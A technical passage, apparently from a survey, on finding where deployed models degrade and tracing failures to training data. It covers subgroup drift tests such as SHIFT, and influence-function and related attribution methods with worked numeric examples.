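Pooling cases into subgroups reduces the noise in excess loss, but the analyst rarely knows in advance which subgroup to look at. With 20 yes-or-no traits, there are 40 subgroups defined by one trait and 760 defined by two. If nothing has changed and the analyst tests all 800 at the 5% level, about 40 will appear to have got worse.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 800, the number of tests. In a subgroup of 100 cases with a usual error rate of 10%, the standard error is 3 points. A single test would flag a rise of about 5 points, but the corrected test would flag only rises of about 11.5 points or more, so it would miss many real problems.

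Testing for drift one feature at a time also produces false alarms. An earlier version of the survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), applied such a test to data that had not changed. The data appeared to drift more as the number of features grew, because some feature always differed by chance. The paper advises against feature-by-feature tests on data with many features when false alarms are a serious problem.

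A subgroup with a high loss in the live window may have had just as high a loss before. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* that most existing methods for finding weak subgroups look at a single population, and many give an estimate without a statistical test. Their method, SHIFT, looks for subgroups that have become worse and tests whether the change could be due to chance. A different approach groups errors by the training examples that influenced them.

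### How SHIFT works

The analyst chooses two numbers before starting. The minimum subgroup size, ε, is the smallest share of the cases that a subgroup must make up in both windows. The tolerance, τ, is the largest rise in loss that the analyst is willing to ignore. SHIFT then runs two "where" tests. The test for outcome shift starts from the hypothesis that every large enough subgroup A satisfies

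E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A] ≤ τ.

The test for covariate shift starts from

E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A] ≤ τ.

Rejecting either hypothesis means that at least one subgroup has got worse by more than the tolerance.

With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender should find an outcome shift, since the error rate on the self-employed rose by 10 points. It should not find a covariate shift, because the old error rates imply no change within either group and a rise of only 3 points overall. Covariate shift still caused 3 of the 7 points lost, so failing to detect it doesn't mean it had no effect.

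SHIFT avoids testing hundreds of subgroups by splitting the data. It uses one part to fit models of Z₀ and Z₁ and propose a single subgroup, which for outcome shift consists of all inputs where the estimated rise Z₁(x) − Z₀(x) exceeds τ. It uses the other part to measure the average excess loss in that subgroup and test whether it exceeds τ, with a correction for errors in the fitted models. Because the test uses different cases from those used to choose the subgroup, the chance of a false alarm stays at about 5% with enough data, however many subgroups the search covered. However, splitting leaves a smaller sample for each step, and SHIFT can miss a real problem if the search proposes the wrong subgroup. The 5% rate also applies only to a single run, so the chance of a false alarm rises if an operator repeats the analysis every month or tries several tolerances until one gives a result.

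The covariate test can also raise a misleading alarm. Suppose a subgroup contains patients who are over 80 or on dialysis, and the model predicts poorly for dialysis patients but no worse for older ones. If fewer patients over 80 arrive, dialysis patients make up more of the subgroup and its error rate rises, although nothing relevant to the model has changed. Singh and colleagues therefore remove features that are uncorrelated with the loss before running this test.

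If a "where" test finds a problem, SHIFT runs "how" tests on sets of variables chosen by the analyst. For outcome shift, the hypothesis is that the new outcomes depend only on the old predicted risk and the variables in one set. For covariate shift, the hypothesis is that only the distribution of those variables changed, and the other variables relate to them as before. The set is a possible explanation if the hypothesized change accounts for the rise in loss, to within τ, in every large enough subgroup.

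Unlike the "where" tests, the "how" tests start from the hypothesis that a set of variables does explain the rise. SHIFT flags every set for which it can't reject this hypothesis, so a small sample produces too many explanations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may flag more sets than necessary but consider this acceptable if the aim is to avoid missing a possible remedy. An expert then has to work out which flagged variable is the real cause.

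### SHIFT in simulation

In one simulation, outcomes changed only in a subgroup that made up 7.8% of the data, and overall accuracy fell by 0.5 points. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of the simulated datasets. Of two general-purpose tests for differences between distributions, KCI detected it in 26% and MMD in 6%. When the inputs changed instead, SHIFT detected the change in 94% of the datasets, MMD in 46% and KCI in none.

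Even the best of the three missed the outcome shift almost half the time. Its description of the affected subgroup was only 74% accurate for the outcome shift and 42% for the covariate shift, so it can correctly detect a shift and still list some of the wrong cases. The paper reports 8,000 cases per population in its main text but 2,000 in an appendix, which makes it hard to say how much data this level of detection requires.

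Singh and colleagues report that SHIFT can detect changes in datasets of 500 cases, where a 5% subgroup has only 25 members, but they recommend setting ε so that a subgroup contains at least 100. This agrees with the lender's figures, where the 10-point rise is about twice the standard error for 100 applicants but barely more than the standard error for 25.

### Health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana

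Singh and colleagues trained a neural network on census data from Nebraska to predict whether a person has public health insurance. Its accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points when they applied it to Louisiana. In the Nebraska data, 19.9% of people had public insurance, compared with 40.4% in Louisiana.

SHIFT found both kinds of shift with the tolerance and the minimum size each set at 5%. The outcome-shift subgroup contained 50.6% of the Louisiana cases, and accuracy within it fell by 19.4 points. People who were unemployed, or whose parents were outside the labour force, were among those most affected. The "how" tests covered five groups of variables and flagged demographics as a possible explanation for both kinds of shift.

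The researchers used this result to design a targeted update. They trained a new model on 2,000 Louisiana cases, using only the old model's prediction and the demographic variables as inputs. They applied it only to the subgroup and kept the old model for everyone else. They compared this update with retraining on all variables for everyone. The table shows AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, with 95% intervals in brackets.

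| Model | All Louisiana cases | Subgroup where the old model got worse | Subgroup harmed by general retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) | not reported |
| General retraining | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) | 41.8 (24.6–59.2) |
| Targeted update | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) | 66.4 (46.8–83.6) |

The targeted update clearly improved on the original model, but the evidence that it beat general retraining is weaker. The two updates' overall scores differ by 1.8 points with overlapping intervals, and the updates did about equally well in the subgroup that SHIFT first identified. Singh and colleagues do not report an interval for the difference between the two updates on the same people.

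The last column shows the largest difference, but its intervals are very wide. The comparison was also likely to favour the targeted update, because the researchers found that subgroup by running SHIFT again to look for people whom general retraining had harmed. The result still shows why an operator might prefer a limited change, since general retraining raised the average while apparently making the model worse for some people.

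### Hospital readmission

In the other case study, a model predicts whether a patient with heart failure will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The researchers trained it at an academic hospital and applied it to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall. SHIFT again found both kinds of shift. The subgroup it identified for covariate shift contained 41.8% of the new hospital's cases, and accuracy in that subgroup fell by 15.4 points.

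SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits more strongly than any other variable, for both covariate and outcome shift. Singh and colleagues suggest that when a variable is flagged for both, its definition may have changed. They checked how each hospital's data had been prepared and found that the two hospitals had extracted the number of visits differently. After they corrected this, the covariate test no longer found a significant drop in any subgroup.

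The same paper remarks that patients of safety-net hospitals go to emergency departments for very different reasons. That would also change what the number of visits means, and it would have sounded just as convincing as an explanation. An operator who accepted it might have retrained the model on wrongly extracted data. SHIFT's output fits both explanations, but the correction and the second test supported the extraction error. The second test shows only that SHIFT no longer detected a covariate shift above the tolerance, not that the extraction error caused the whole 6.1-point drop.

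### Text and other unstructured data

The "where" tests can also run on text if a model first converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Singh and colleagues tried this with a classifier of toxic internet comments, comparing comments that mention women with all the others. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on the comments that mention women, but SHIFT found evidence of a subgroup, at least 5% of the comments, in which covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. It found no evidence of outcome shift.

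The 768 numbers in each embedding have no readable meaning, so the "how" tests can't identify a cause. The researchers instead compared comments in the subgroup using the language model GPT-4o and their own reading. Comments that mentioned women discussed politics, society, race and identity more often than the others did. This may explain the lower accuracy, but the researchers came up with this description after the search. To test it, an analyst could collect new comments on these topics and measure the classifier's accuracy on them.

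### When outcomes are scarce

SHIFT needs outcomes from both windows. If experts must determine each outcome, they may only have time for a sample, and a random sample may contain too few cases from a small affected subgroup. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) describes PASS, a method for choosing which outcomes to collect. At each step, PASS divides the labeling budget between regions of the data that already look suspicious and regions that nobody has checked recently.

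PASS checks the suspicious places by picking earlier cases with probability proportional to the model's squared error on them, then requesting outcomes for nearby inputs. It checks the neglected places by dividing the input space into cells and drawing cells at random, with a higher chance of accepting a cell the longer it has gone unchecked. It then tracks running averages of the largest errors and of how much the errors vary, and raises an alarm if either exceeds a preset limit.

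The method suits a machine that an engineer can test at any setting. A hospital can't choose its patients' characteristics, so it would have to find real patients close to the points selected. PASS also uses the raw error rather than the excess loss, so it will spend part of the budget on regions that were always hard to predict. Ten features with five intervals each give almost 10 million cells, and nearly all of them will never have been checked, so searching for neglected places amounts to picking points at random.

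PASS selects cases that are unrepresentative by design, so their average loss will usually overstate the average loss across the whole live window. An operator who uses PASS to find the affected cases still needs a separate random sample to measure the size of the drop.

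## Which training examples made the model fail?

After finding the live cases behind a drop in performance, an analyst can look for the training examples that led the model to get them wrong. Most training data attribution methods do this by estimating how the model would have behaved if trained on different data.

### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct method is to remove one training example, retrain the model and measure what changes. Cook's distance, which dates from 1977, does this for linear regression. It measures how far the predictions move when the analyst leaves out one observation.

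*Influential Instances*, a textbook chapter, applies the idea to a random forest that predicts a penguin's sex from its body measurements. The training data contained 222 penguins, so the analysis required retraining the model 222 times. Removing the most influential penguin changed the predicted probability of being female by 1.2 percentage points on average. Retraining works for any kind of model but soon becomes too slow. If a model takes a day to train and has 1,000 training examples, the analysis takes almost three years.

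Retraining is also noisy, because neural networks usually start from random parameters and receive the data in random order. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) warns that this randomness can hide the effect of a single example. To detect the effect, an analyst would have to retrain several times with and without the example and compare the averages.

### The influence function

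The influence function uses only the trained model to estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining. Hampel developed it for robust statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on training example z, and let L(θ) be its average over the n training examples. The trained model has the parameters θ̂ that minimize L.

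The derivation uses two kinds of derivative. The gradient, ∇ℓ, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that measure how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives of L that measure its curvature, which is how fast each slope changes as each parameter changes. The gradient of L is zero at θ̂, because otherwise a small step downhill would lower the average loss.

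Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes L(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ). If ε is −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as removing z. Whatever the value of ε, the slope must be zero at the new minimum θ_ε:

∇L(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ_ε) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ_ε/dε) + ∇ℓ(z; θ̂) = 0, so dθ_ε/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂).

If the parameters kept moving at this rate until ε reached −1/n, they would change by (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂). Multiplying by the gradient of the target quantity D gives the estimated effect of removing z:

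D(without z) − D(with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇D(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂).

The raised T means the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added to give a single number. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a paper on image generators, explains that H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂) approximates how the parameters would move, and ∇D measures how that movement would affect the target quantity.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how much other data affects the same parameters. Suppose one parameter of the hospital's model affects only frail patients. If the archive holds few of them, the average loss barely changes as this parameter moves, so the curvature is low and its inverse is high. With 200 frail patients in the archive instead of 20,000, each frail patient's record would move the parameter about 100 times as far.

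When D is the live loss, a negative result means the example is harmful. Many papers instead report the effect of adding weight to an example, which has the opposite sign. An operator should check which convention a tool uses before deleting examples.

### A model with one parameter

A model that predicts the same number θ for every case shows how the formula works and where it goes wrong. Its loss is half the squared error, ½(y − θ)². The training outcomes are 1, 1, 1 and 5, so the model predicts their mean, 2, which minimizes the average loss. The live window contains one case with outcome 1, and the reference window contains one with outcome 2.

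The gradient of the loss is θ − y, which is 2 − 5 = −3 for the training example with outcome 5. The Hessian is 1. For the live case, the gradient is 2 − 1 = 1. The predicted effect of removing the 5 is therefore

¼ × 1 × 1 × (−3) = −0.75.

If the analyst really removes the 5 and retrains, the model predicts 1 for every case.

| | Loss with the 5 | Loss without it | Predicted change | Actual change |
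|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live case (outcome 1) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Reference case (outcome 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Gap (live minus reference) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.0 |

The formula correctly identifies the 5 as harmful to the live case, but the predicted fall of 0.75 is impossible because the loss was only 0.5. The formula moves the model's prediction from 2 to 1.25, while retraining moves it to 1. It also treats the live loss as a straight line with slope 1, although the loss flattens as the prediction approaches 1. These two errors partly cancel, so correcting only the parameter's movement would make the estimate worse, at −1.

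Both errors shrink when each example is a smaller part of the data. With 300 outcomes equal to 1 and 100 equal to 5, the formula predicts that removing one of the 5s will change the live loss by −0.00750, and the actual change is −0.00749.

In the last row of the table, removing the 5 reverses the gap between the windows, but half of the change of 1.0 comes from added loss on the reference case, on which the model used to be exactly right. An operator who ranks training examples only by their effect on the gap may therefore delete examples that keep the model accurate on its old cases. The effects on live loss and reference loss should be reported separately.

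### What to use as the target quantity

The target quantity can be almost any number that depends on the model. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper that evaluates influence functions, requires only that the quantity be differentiable, meaning that it varies smoothly with the parameters. Accuracy does not qualify because a tiny change in the parameters almost never turns a wrong prediction into a right one, so the gradient of accuracy is nearly always zero and every training example would score zero. Analysts therefore use a smooth substitute, usually the loss or the margin log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

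An example's influence on the average live loss is the average of its influences on the individual live cases, because gradients can be added. Its influence on the gap is its influence on the live loss minus its influence on the reference loss. The analyst can average the gradients within each window first, so computing both effects takes two calculations, however many cases the windows contain.

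A target made up only of failures, such as the 90 errors at the new clinic, leaves out the effect that removing a training example would have on patients the model rated correctly. Suppose all 90 are patients whom the model wrongly rated as safe. Any training example that lowers predicted risk in general will then look harmful, because removing it would raise the predicted risk of all 90. But removing it would also raise the predicted risk of patients correctly rated as safe, and some of them would become false alarms. The loss on all 300 of the clinic's patients includes both effects.

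The same training example can help with one target and harm another. In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) used the influence formula with three targets: the loss on a validation set, the difference in average predictions between two social groups, and the loss on inputs altered to mislead the model. On a small synthetic dataset, most training examples helped accuracy but harmed fairness. They then removed the examples with the most harmful scores from four real datasets, up to 5% of the training data. Fairness and robustness to the altered inputs improved considerably. Accuracy hardly changed, except on a dataset of bank customers, where it rose by 10%.

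### Applying the formula to large models

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (it curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum) and that training has reached this minimum. Logistic regression can satisfy both assumptions, but neural networks usually satisfy neither, and their Hessian may have no inverse. The usual remedy is either to add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal (damping) or to replace the Hessian with a similar matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. Deng and colleagues report that the scores are sensitive to the amount of damping.

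Bae and colleagues (2022) found that, for neural networks, the formula approximates the effect of removing an example while holding the model's predictions close to their current values, rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. The scores may still be useful for ranking examples, but a score of −0.02 no longer means that retraining without the example would lower the live loss by 0.02.

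The Hessian is also too large to handle directly. A network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC avoid this by treating each layer separately and approximating its part of the matrix with two much smaller ones. Other methods approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a single gradient in repeated steps, without forming the inverse itself. With either approach, the analyst still needs a gradient for every training example, which for a language model can mean going through the whole training set again.

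Influence functions can also miss mislabeled data that the model has memorized. Deng and colleagues cite work by Hammoudeh and Lowd showing that influence functions rank an example as unimportant if the model fits it confidently, because its gradient is then close to zero. Suppose the hospital's model is a large neural network that has memorized the 200 mislabeled hospice records. Its loss on them is nearly zero, so they may rank near the bottom of the list even though they caused the errors.

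Random forests and other tree-based models, which are common for tabular data, have no gradients of this kind, so the formula does not apply to them. The analyst can instead use a method based on retraining, or trace the errors of a simpler substitute model to training examples. Chhabra and colleagues take the second approach with neural networks by fitting a linear model to the network's internal features and computing influences for the linear model. The results describe the substitute, so they are informative about the original only to the extent that both models make the same errors for the same reasons.

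### Tracing gradients along training

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training run as it happened. Each time the model takes a training step on example z, the target quantity rises or falls a little. TracIn adds up these changes, estimating their total as

Σ η_t ∇D(θ_t)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θ_t),

where the sum runs over the steps t that used z, and η_t is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A positive total means that training on z lowered D. The method needs no Hessian. To save time, analysts usually calculate the sum at only a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. An early checkpoint may come from before the model memorized a mislabeled record, when the gradient on that record was still large.

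The total measures an example's effect during training, which can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose the constant model starts training at θ = 0. At first the 5 helps the live case, because it pulls the prediction up from 0 towards 1. Once the prediction passes 1, the 5 does harm. After the model has settled at 2, each further step on the 5 still adds to its harmful total, even though steps on the three 1s cancel its effect and the model no longer changes. The score therefore depends on how long training lasted. TracIn also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers train most generative models with other optimizers. Deng and colleagues say that TracIn is popular because it is easy to use and needs fairly little compute, but that it often does worse than other methods in quantitative tests.

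In 2019, Hara and colleagues proposed a related approach that does estimate the effect of removal. It starts from the training step that would have been missing without z, then uses the Hessian at each later step to calculate how the resulting small difference in the parameters would have grown or shrunk. This requires neither a convex loss nor a finished training run, but it does require a detailed record of the run.

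SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) reduces the computation this approach needs by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. It also averages over the possible orders of the training examples, so its result does not depend on any single order. The segments can correspond to phases of training, which would suit a model trained first on general data and then on the hospital's own records.

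### Compressed and stored gradients

TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, is closely related to the influence function. It treats the model's margin as a linear function of the parameters, which lets it approximate the Hessian using only gradients. It then compresses each gradient by random projection, which mixes a long list of numbers into a much shorter one while roughly preserving the dot products between lists. It averages the scores over several trained models to reduce the effect of randomness. In its largest language-model experiment, TRAK used ten models and compressed each gradient from 300 million numbers, one per parameter, to 4,000.

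Once an analyst has stored the compressed gradients, each new question requires computing only one more gradient and quickly comparing it with the stored ones. Deng and colleagues consider this the most practical approach for large models. Building the store takes a lot of computation, because most tools go through the training data again after training.

*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) removes this extra pass by compressing and saving gradients as training computes them, instead of discarding them. It also saves the statistics needed for a K-FAC approximation of the Hessian. In short fine-tuning runs of the language model Pythia-1B, this added 2.6% to training time, compared with 10.7% for the fastest configuration of LogIX, an existing tool. With Pythia-6.9B, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%.

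On a small model, Traceprop's attributions were about as good as LogIX's, so its advantage is speed. Nautiyal, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, also reports that Traceprop was no better at finding mislabeled examples than much simpler scores, such as the size of each example's gradient. Traceprop also suits the study of degradation because it stores gradients during training, which lets the operator later trace failures on live cases that did not exist at the time. Some other methods that run during training need the test cases in advance. Logging must be on before training starts, so Traceprop cannot help with a deployed model that was trained without logging.

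Some methods avoid computing a gradient for each training example. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called AirRep, which trains a small text encoder instead. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 different subsets of examples and recorded the resulting losses on test questions. From these results, the encoder learned to predict which subsets helped with which questions. It scores new examples nearly 100 times faster than gradient-based methods, but producing its training data took 10,000 fine-tuning runs.

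*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reverses the usual calculation by starting from a text that the model generated. It creates two adjusted versions of the model, one more likely to produce the text and one less likely. It then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two versions. This method suits a case with one puzzling output and a huge training set. However, the ranking uses the absolute size of the difference, so it doesn't separate harmful examples from helpful ones.

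In a language model's training data, a long document may contain only one relevant sentence. Most gradient methods score a document by its average loss over all tokens (words or pieces of words), which dilutes that sentence's effect on the score. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes scoring the tokens separately and combining only the highest scores. It also notes that simple word matching does better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others, so operators should run word matching as a comparison.

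### Training on many subsets

Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. The analyst trains many models on random subsets of the data and records the target quantity for each. A linear regression then predicts the target quantity from which examples were in the subset, and each example's coefficient is its score. The method needs no gradients, so it also works for tree-based models. It assumes that the effects of examples add up, and it requires one training run per subset, which is feasible for a credit model that trains in seconds but not for a large language model.

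Data Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019; Jia et al., 2019) applies the Shapley rule to training examples. Now v(C) is the performance of a model trained on the set C. An example's score is the average improvement from adding it to every possible subset of the other examples. Computing this exactly for n examples would take 2ⁿ training runs. Sampling reduces the number, but the standard methods still need at least about n runs.

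The scores add up to the model's whole performance, which makes Data Shapley attractive for dividing payment among data suppliers. It is less obviously suited to explaining degradation. An operator deciding whether to delete a record wants to know how a model trained on the rest of the archive will perform. The Shapley value also includes the record's effect in archives too small for anyone to use, such as those with ten or a hundred records.

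Jia and colleagues found that sorting the training examples by distance is enough to compute exact Shapley values for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples. Analysts apply this method to neural networks by measuring distance in the network's internal features. Chhabra and colleagues object that the resulting values are not specific to the model in use and that the method handles only accuracy, not targets such as fairness.

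### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly for neural networks. It gives each training example a weight w_i, normally 1, and treats the final model as a function of these weights. Each training step is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the whole run. The REPLAY algorithm computes this derivative by working backwards from the final model to the start of training. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one target quantity and takes about as much compute as training the model.

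This method requires repeatable training, so Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters and the order of the data. They call this single-model attribution. It describes how this particular model would have differed with different training data, whereas most other methods describe what a newly trained model would do on average. When a model is already failing in service, that particular model is usually the one that matters. To choose data for the next version, they suggest averaging over several runs.

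Training must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, but developers can often adapt them. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a study of how models acquire mathematical ability, found that the validity of MAGIC's attributions depended on the training recipe. An operator who may want to use MAGIC should therefore choose a suitable recipe and save the starting state and data order before training.

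"Exact" refers to the derivative, which describes the effect of tiny changes in an example's weight. Removing an example is a larger change, so the prediction can be off. In the constant model, the influence function was also exact, yet it predicted a change of −0.75 where the actual change was −0.5. For random removals of 1% of the training data, MAGIC still predicted the resulting losses almost perfectly.

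The main drawback is that explaining each of the clinic's 90 errors separately would take 90 replays. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one replay can handle any weighted sum of target quantities, so the average live loss and the average reference loss take one replay each. For individual cases, they propose two methods, MAGE and SPELL, which replay a few well-chosen mixtures of cases and estimate the rest from them. They tested these methods on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters, far smaller than the language models most operators use.

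The choice of method often depends on what the operator has kept.

| Method | What the operator needs | Main cost for one target quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | The final model and the training data | A gradient for each example, plus a Hessian approximation |
| TracIn | Saved checkpoints and learning rates | A gradient for each example at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints from each segment of training | Gradients and a Hessian approximation for each segment |
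| TRAK | Several trained models or checkpoints | A compressed gradient for each example and model |
| Traceprop | Gradients logged during training | A comparison with the stored gradients |
| Datamodels | The ability to retrain | One training run for each of many subsets |
| Data Shapley | The ability to retrain | At least about one training run per example |
| MAGIC | A repeatable, smooth training run | About one further training run |

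### When the cause is missing data

All these methods attribute the failure to examples the model was trained on, so their rankings cannot show directly that it failed because it had too few examples of a new kind.

Suppose the constant model's training outcomes are 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1, so it predicts 1, and the live case has outcome 3. The live loss is ½ × 2² = 2. The influence formula ranks the 0.9 as the most harmful example and estimates that removing it would lower the loss by 0.05. Removing it and retraining lowers the loss to 1.93. The 0.9 ranks first because it is the training outcome furthest from 3, not because anything is wrong with it. If the analyst instead keeps the 0.9 and adds a training example with outcome 3, the model predicts 1.4 and the loss falls to 1.28.

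The formula will nearly always make some training examples look harmful, even if every record is correct. At the minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, so their influence scores do too. Unless every score is zero, some must be negative, and a negative score marks an example as harmful. The useful information is how much of the loss those examples could explain. Removing the 5 eliminated the live loss entirely in the first example, while removing the worst training example in this one eliminates about 3% of it.

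A second sign of missing data is that the failing live cases resemble few of the training examples. To check this, the analyst can measure the distance from each live case to its nearest training examples, or train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The shared-input decomposition of Cai and colleagues can also help, with the training data as the reference. If unfamiliar inputs account for a large share of the performance loss, that would suggest the model needs more data like them.

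Under outcome shift, training records can be accurate but outdated. If a new treatment now saves patients who used to die, the model learns a pattern from their old records that no longer holds. An influence method should rank these records as harmful to performance on the live window. Deleting them may lower the live loss, but it leaves the model with even less information about such patients. The model needs records of patients who received the new treatment.

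The same applies to the 200 hospice records. Deleting them removes a wrong lesson about frail patients, but also removes frail patients from an archive that may have few. Correcting the outcomes would keep them. The influence formula can estimate the effect of a correction by treating it as removing the old record z and adding the corrected record z′:

(1/n) ∇D(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z; θ̂) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ̂)].

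*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models. It compares deleting the training examples with the highest influence, giving them more weight, and rewriting their responses.

### Estimating the effect of adding data

The influence formula can also estimate the effect of adding a new example. Adding one means setting ε to +1/n instead of −1/n, so the predicted change is the same expression with a minus sign. For the new example with outcome 3, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1. It fell by 0.72, so the estimate had the right sign but was too large.

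The calculation requires a specific candidate with a known outcome. The best candidates are often the live cases, once their outcomes are known. The hospital could take 150 of the clinic's 300 patients as candidates and use the other 150 to measure the loss. Using the same patients for both would make the new data look better than it is, because adding a patient to the training set mainly improves the prediction for that patient. MAGIC can in principle handle additions too, by including the candidates in the data with a weight of zero, but Ilyas and Engstrom emphasize tests of removals.

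If the outcomes aren't known, the analyst has to predict which new examples would help. Chhabra and colleagues fit a decision tree that predicts an example's influence from its features and label. They also apply their approach to active learning, where the analyst chooses which cases an expert should label. The tree learns from the influences of existing examples, so it has little information about kinds of patients that the archive doesn't contain.

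Developers of large language models often need to decide how much data to take from each source. RegMix (2025) trains many small models on different mixtures of sources, then fits another model to predict performance from the proportions. Its predictions might favor more medical text and less news, for example, but they cover only the sources in the experiment.

Matchmaker, an earlier approach that Mallick and colleagues published in 2022, leaves the training data unchanged. It keeps models trained on different batches of past data and, for each live case, uses the model trained on the batch that the case most resembles. This can work well when old conditions return, as with seasonal demand. It can also help with diagnosis by showing which past batch a live case resembles. But if the clinic's patients resemble none of the hospital's past batches, Matchmaker can only choose the least unsuitable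 model, and the hospital will have to collect new records.

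## When is a group of examples responsible, rather than one?

The hospital's 200 mislabeled hospice records lowered the model's performance as a group. An influence score estimates the effect of removing one of them while the other 199 stay, and that effect may be close to zero for every record. The analyst also needs to estimate the effect of removing all 200 at once, which can differ greatly from the sum of the individual effects.

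### Ten copies of one error

Suppose the archive holds 11 records of patients with a rare disease, and one parameter of the model applies only to them. One record is correct and shows that the patient deteriorated (outcome 1). A faulty import created the other ten, all copies of one record with the wrong outcome (0). A model fitted by squared error predicts the average outcome, a risk of 1/11, or 9.1%.

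| Copies removed | Predicted risk | Actual rise (points) | Sum of the single effects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 50.0% | 40.9 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 90.9 | 9.1 |

Leave-one-out retraining would rank every copy as unimportant, although together they account for the whole error. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the general rule for linear regression. Removing c identical copies changes a prediction by

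c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one. Here h is the leverage of a copy, which measures how strongly the model's prediction for a training example depends on that example's own outcome. In the rare-disease example h is 1/11, so the ratio for ten copies is 100.

The ratio is always greater than c, and it grows without limit as the copies become the only data that determine a parameter. If the archive held 10,000 other records of the disease, the ratio would be about 10.01, and adding up the single effects would work well. The sum is therefore least reliable for rare kinds of case, which can cause a large drop in performance when they start to arrive in large numbers.

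### When the scores add up to too much

The opposite error is also possible, where each example looks harmful on its own but removing them together raises the loss. Suppose the model that predicts one constant has the training outcomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5, and the live case has outcome 1. The model predicts 1.67, with a loss of 0.22. Removing either 5 brings the prediction to exactly 1 and the loss to zero, so each looks harmful. The two effects add up to a fall of 0.44, twice the original loss, but removing both 5s lowers the prediction to 0 and raises the loss to 0.5.

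The overshoot here comes from the curvature of the loss, but effects can also cancel when the target quantity is the prediction itself. In one regression example from Hu and colleagues, removing the two points with the largest positive effects changes a test prediction less than removing only the stronger one. Removing the stronger point moves the fitted line, and removing the other then moves the prediction part of the way back.

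### Predicted and actual group effects

In 2019, Koh, Ang and colleagues measured these errors on real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They chose most groups so that the members had something in common, for instance a shared feature value or similar gradients. They then compared the summed influence of each group with the result of retraining without it.

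The two rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 (1 means identical order). The predicted effects often differed in size from the actual ones, and were usually too small. However, the prediction did not reliably understate the effect for groups whose removal lowered the test loss, which are the groups an operator is looking for. A likely reason is that loss cannot fall below zero, but a sum of scores can predict that it will.

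Koh and colleagues could not fully explain the strong correlation. They constructed synthetic data on which the summed influence had the opposite sign to a more accurate estimate, the one-step Newton approximation, which uses the same gradients as the influence formula but recomputes the Hessian without the group. For the ten copies, the influence formula predicts a total rise of 8.3 points, while the Newton approximation gives the correct 90.9. The Newton approximation needs a new matrix inverse for every group, so an analyst can compute it for a dozen suspicious batches but not for every possible group.

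The paper also covers groups that arose naturally. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence, and workers whose examples helped on some genres of text did harm on others. In a second dataset, the labels came from written rules. Rules that labeled more examples had more influence, but more precise rules did not. An operator who suspects a supplier therefore has to measure the effect of its data, because neither volume nor accuracy reliably predicts it.

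These results all come from logistic regression, and Koh and colleagues left open whether they extend to neural networks.

### Searching for the most influential group

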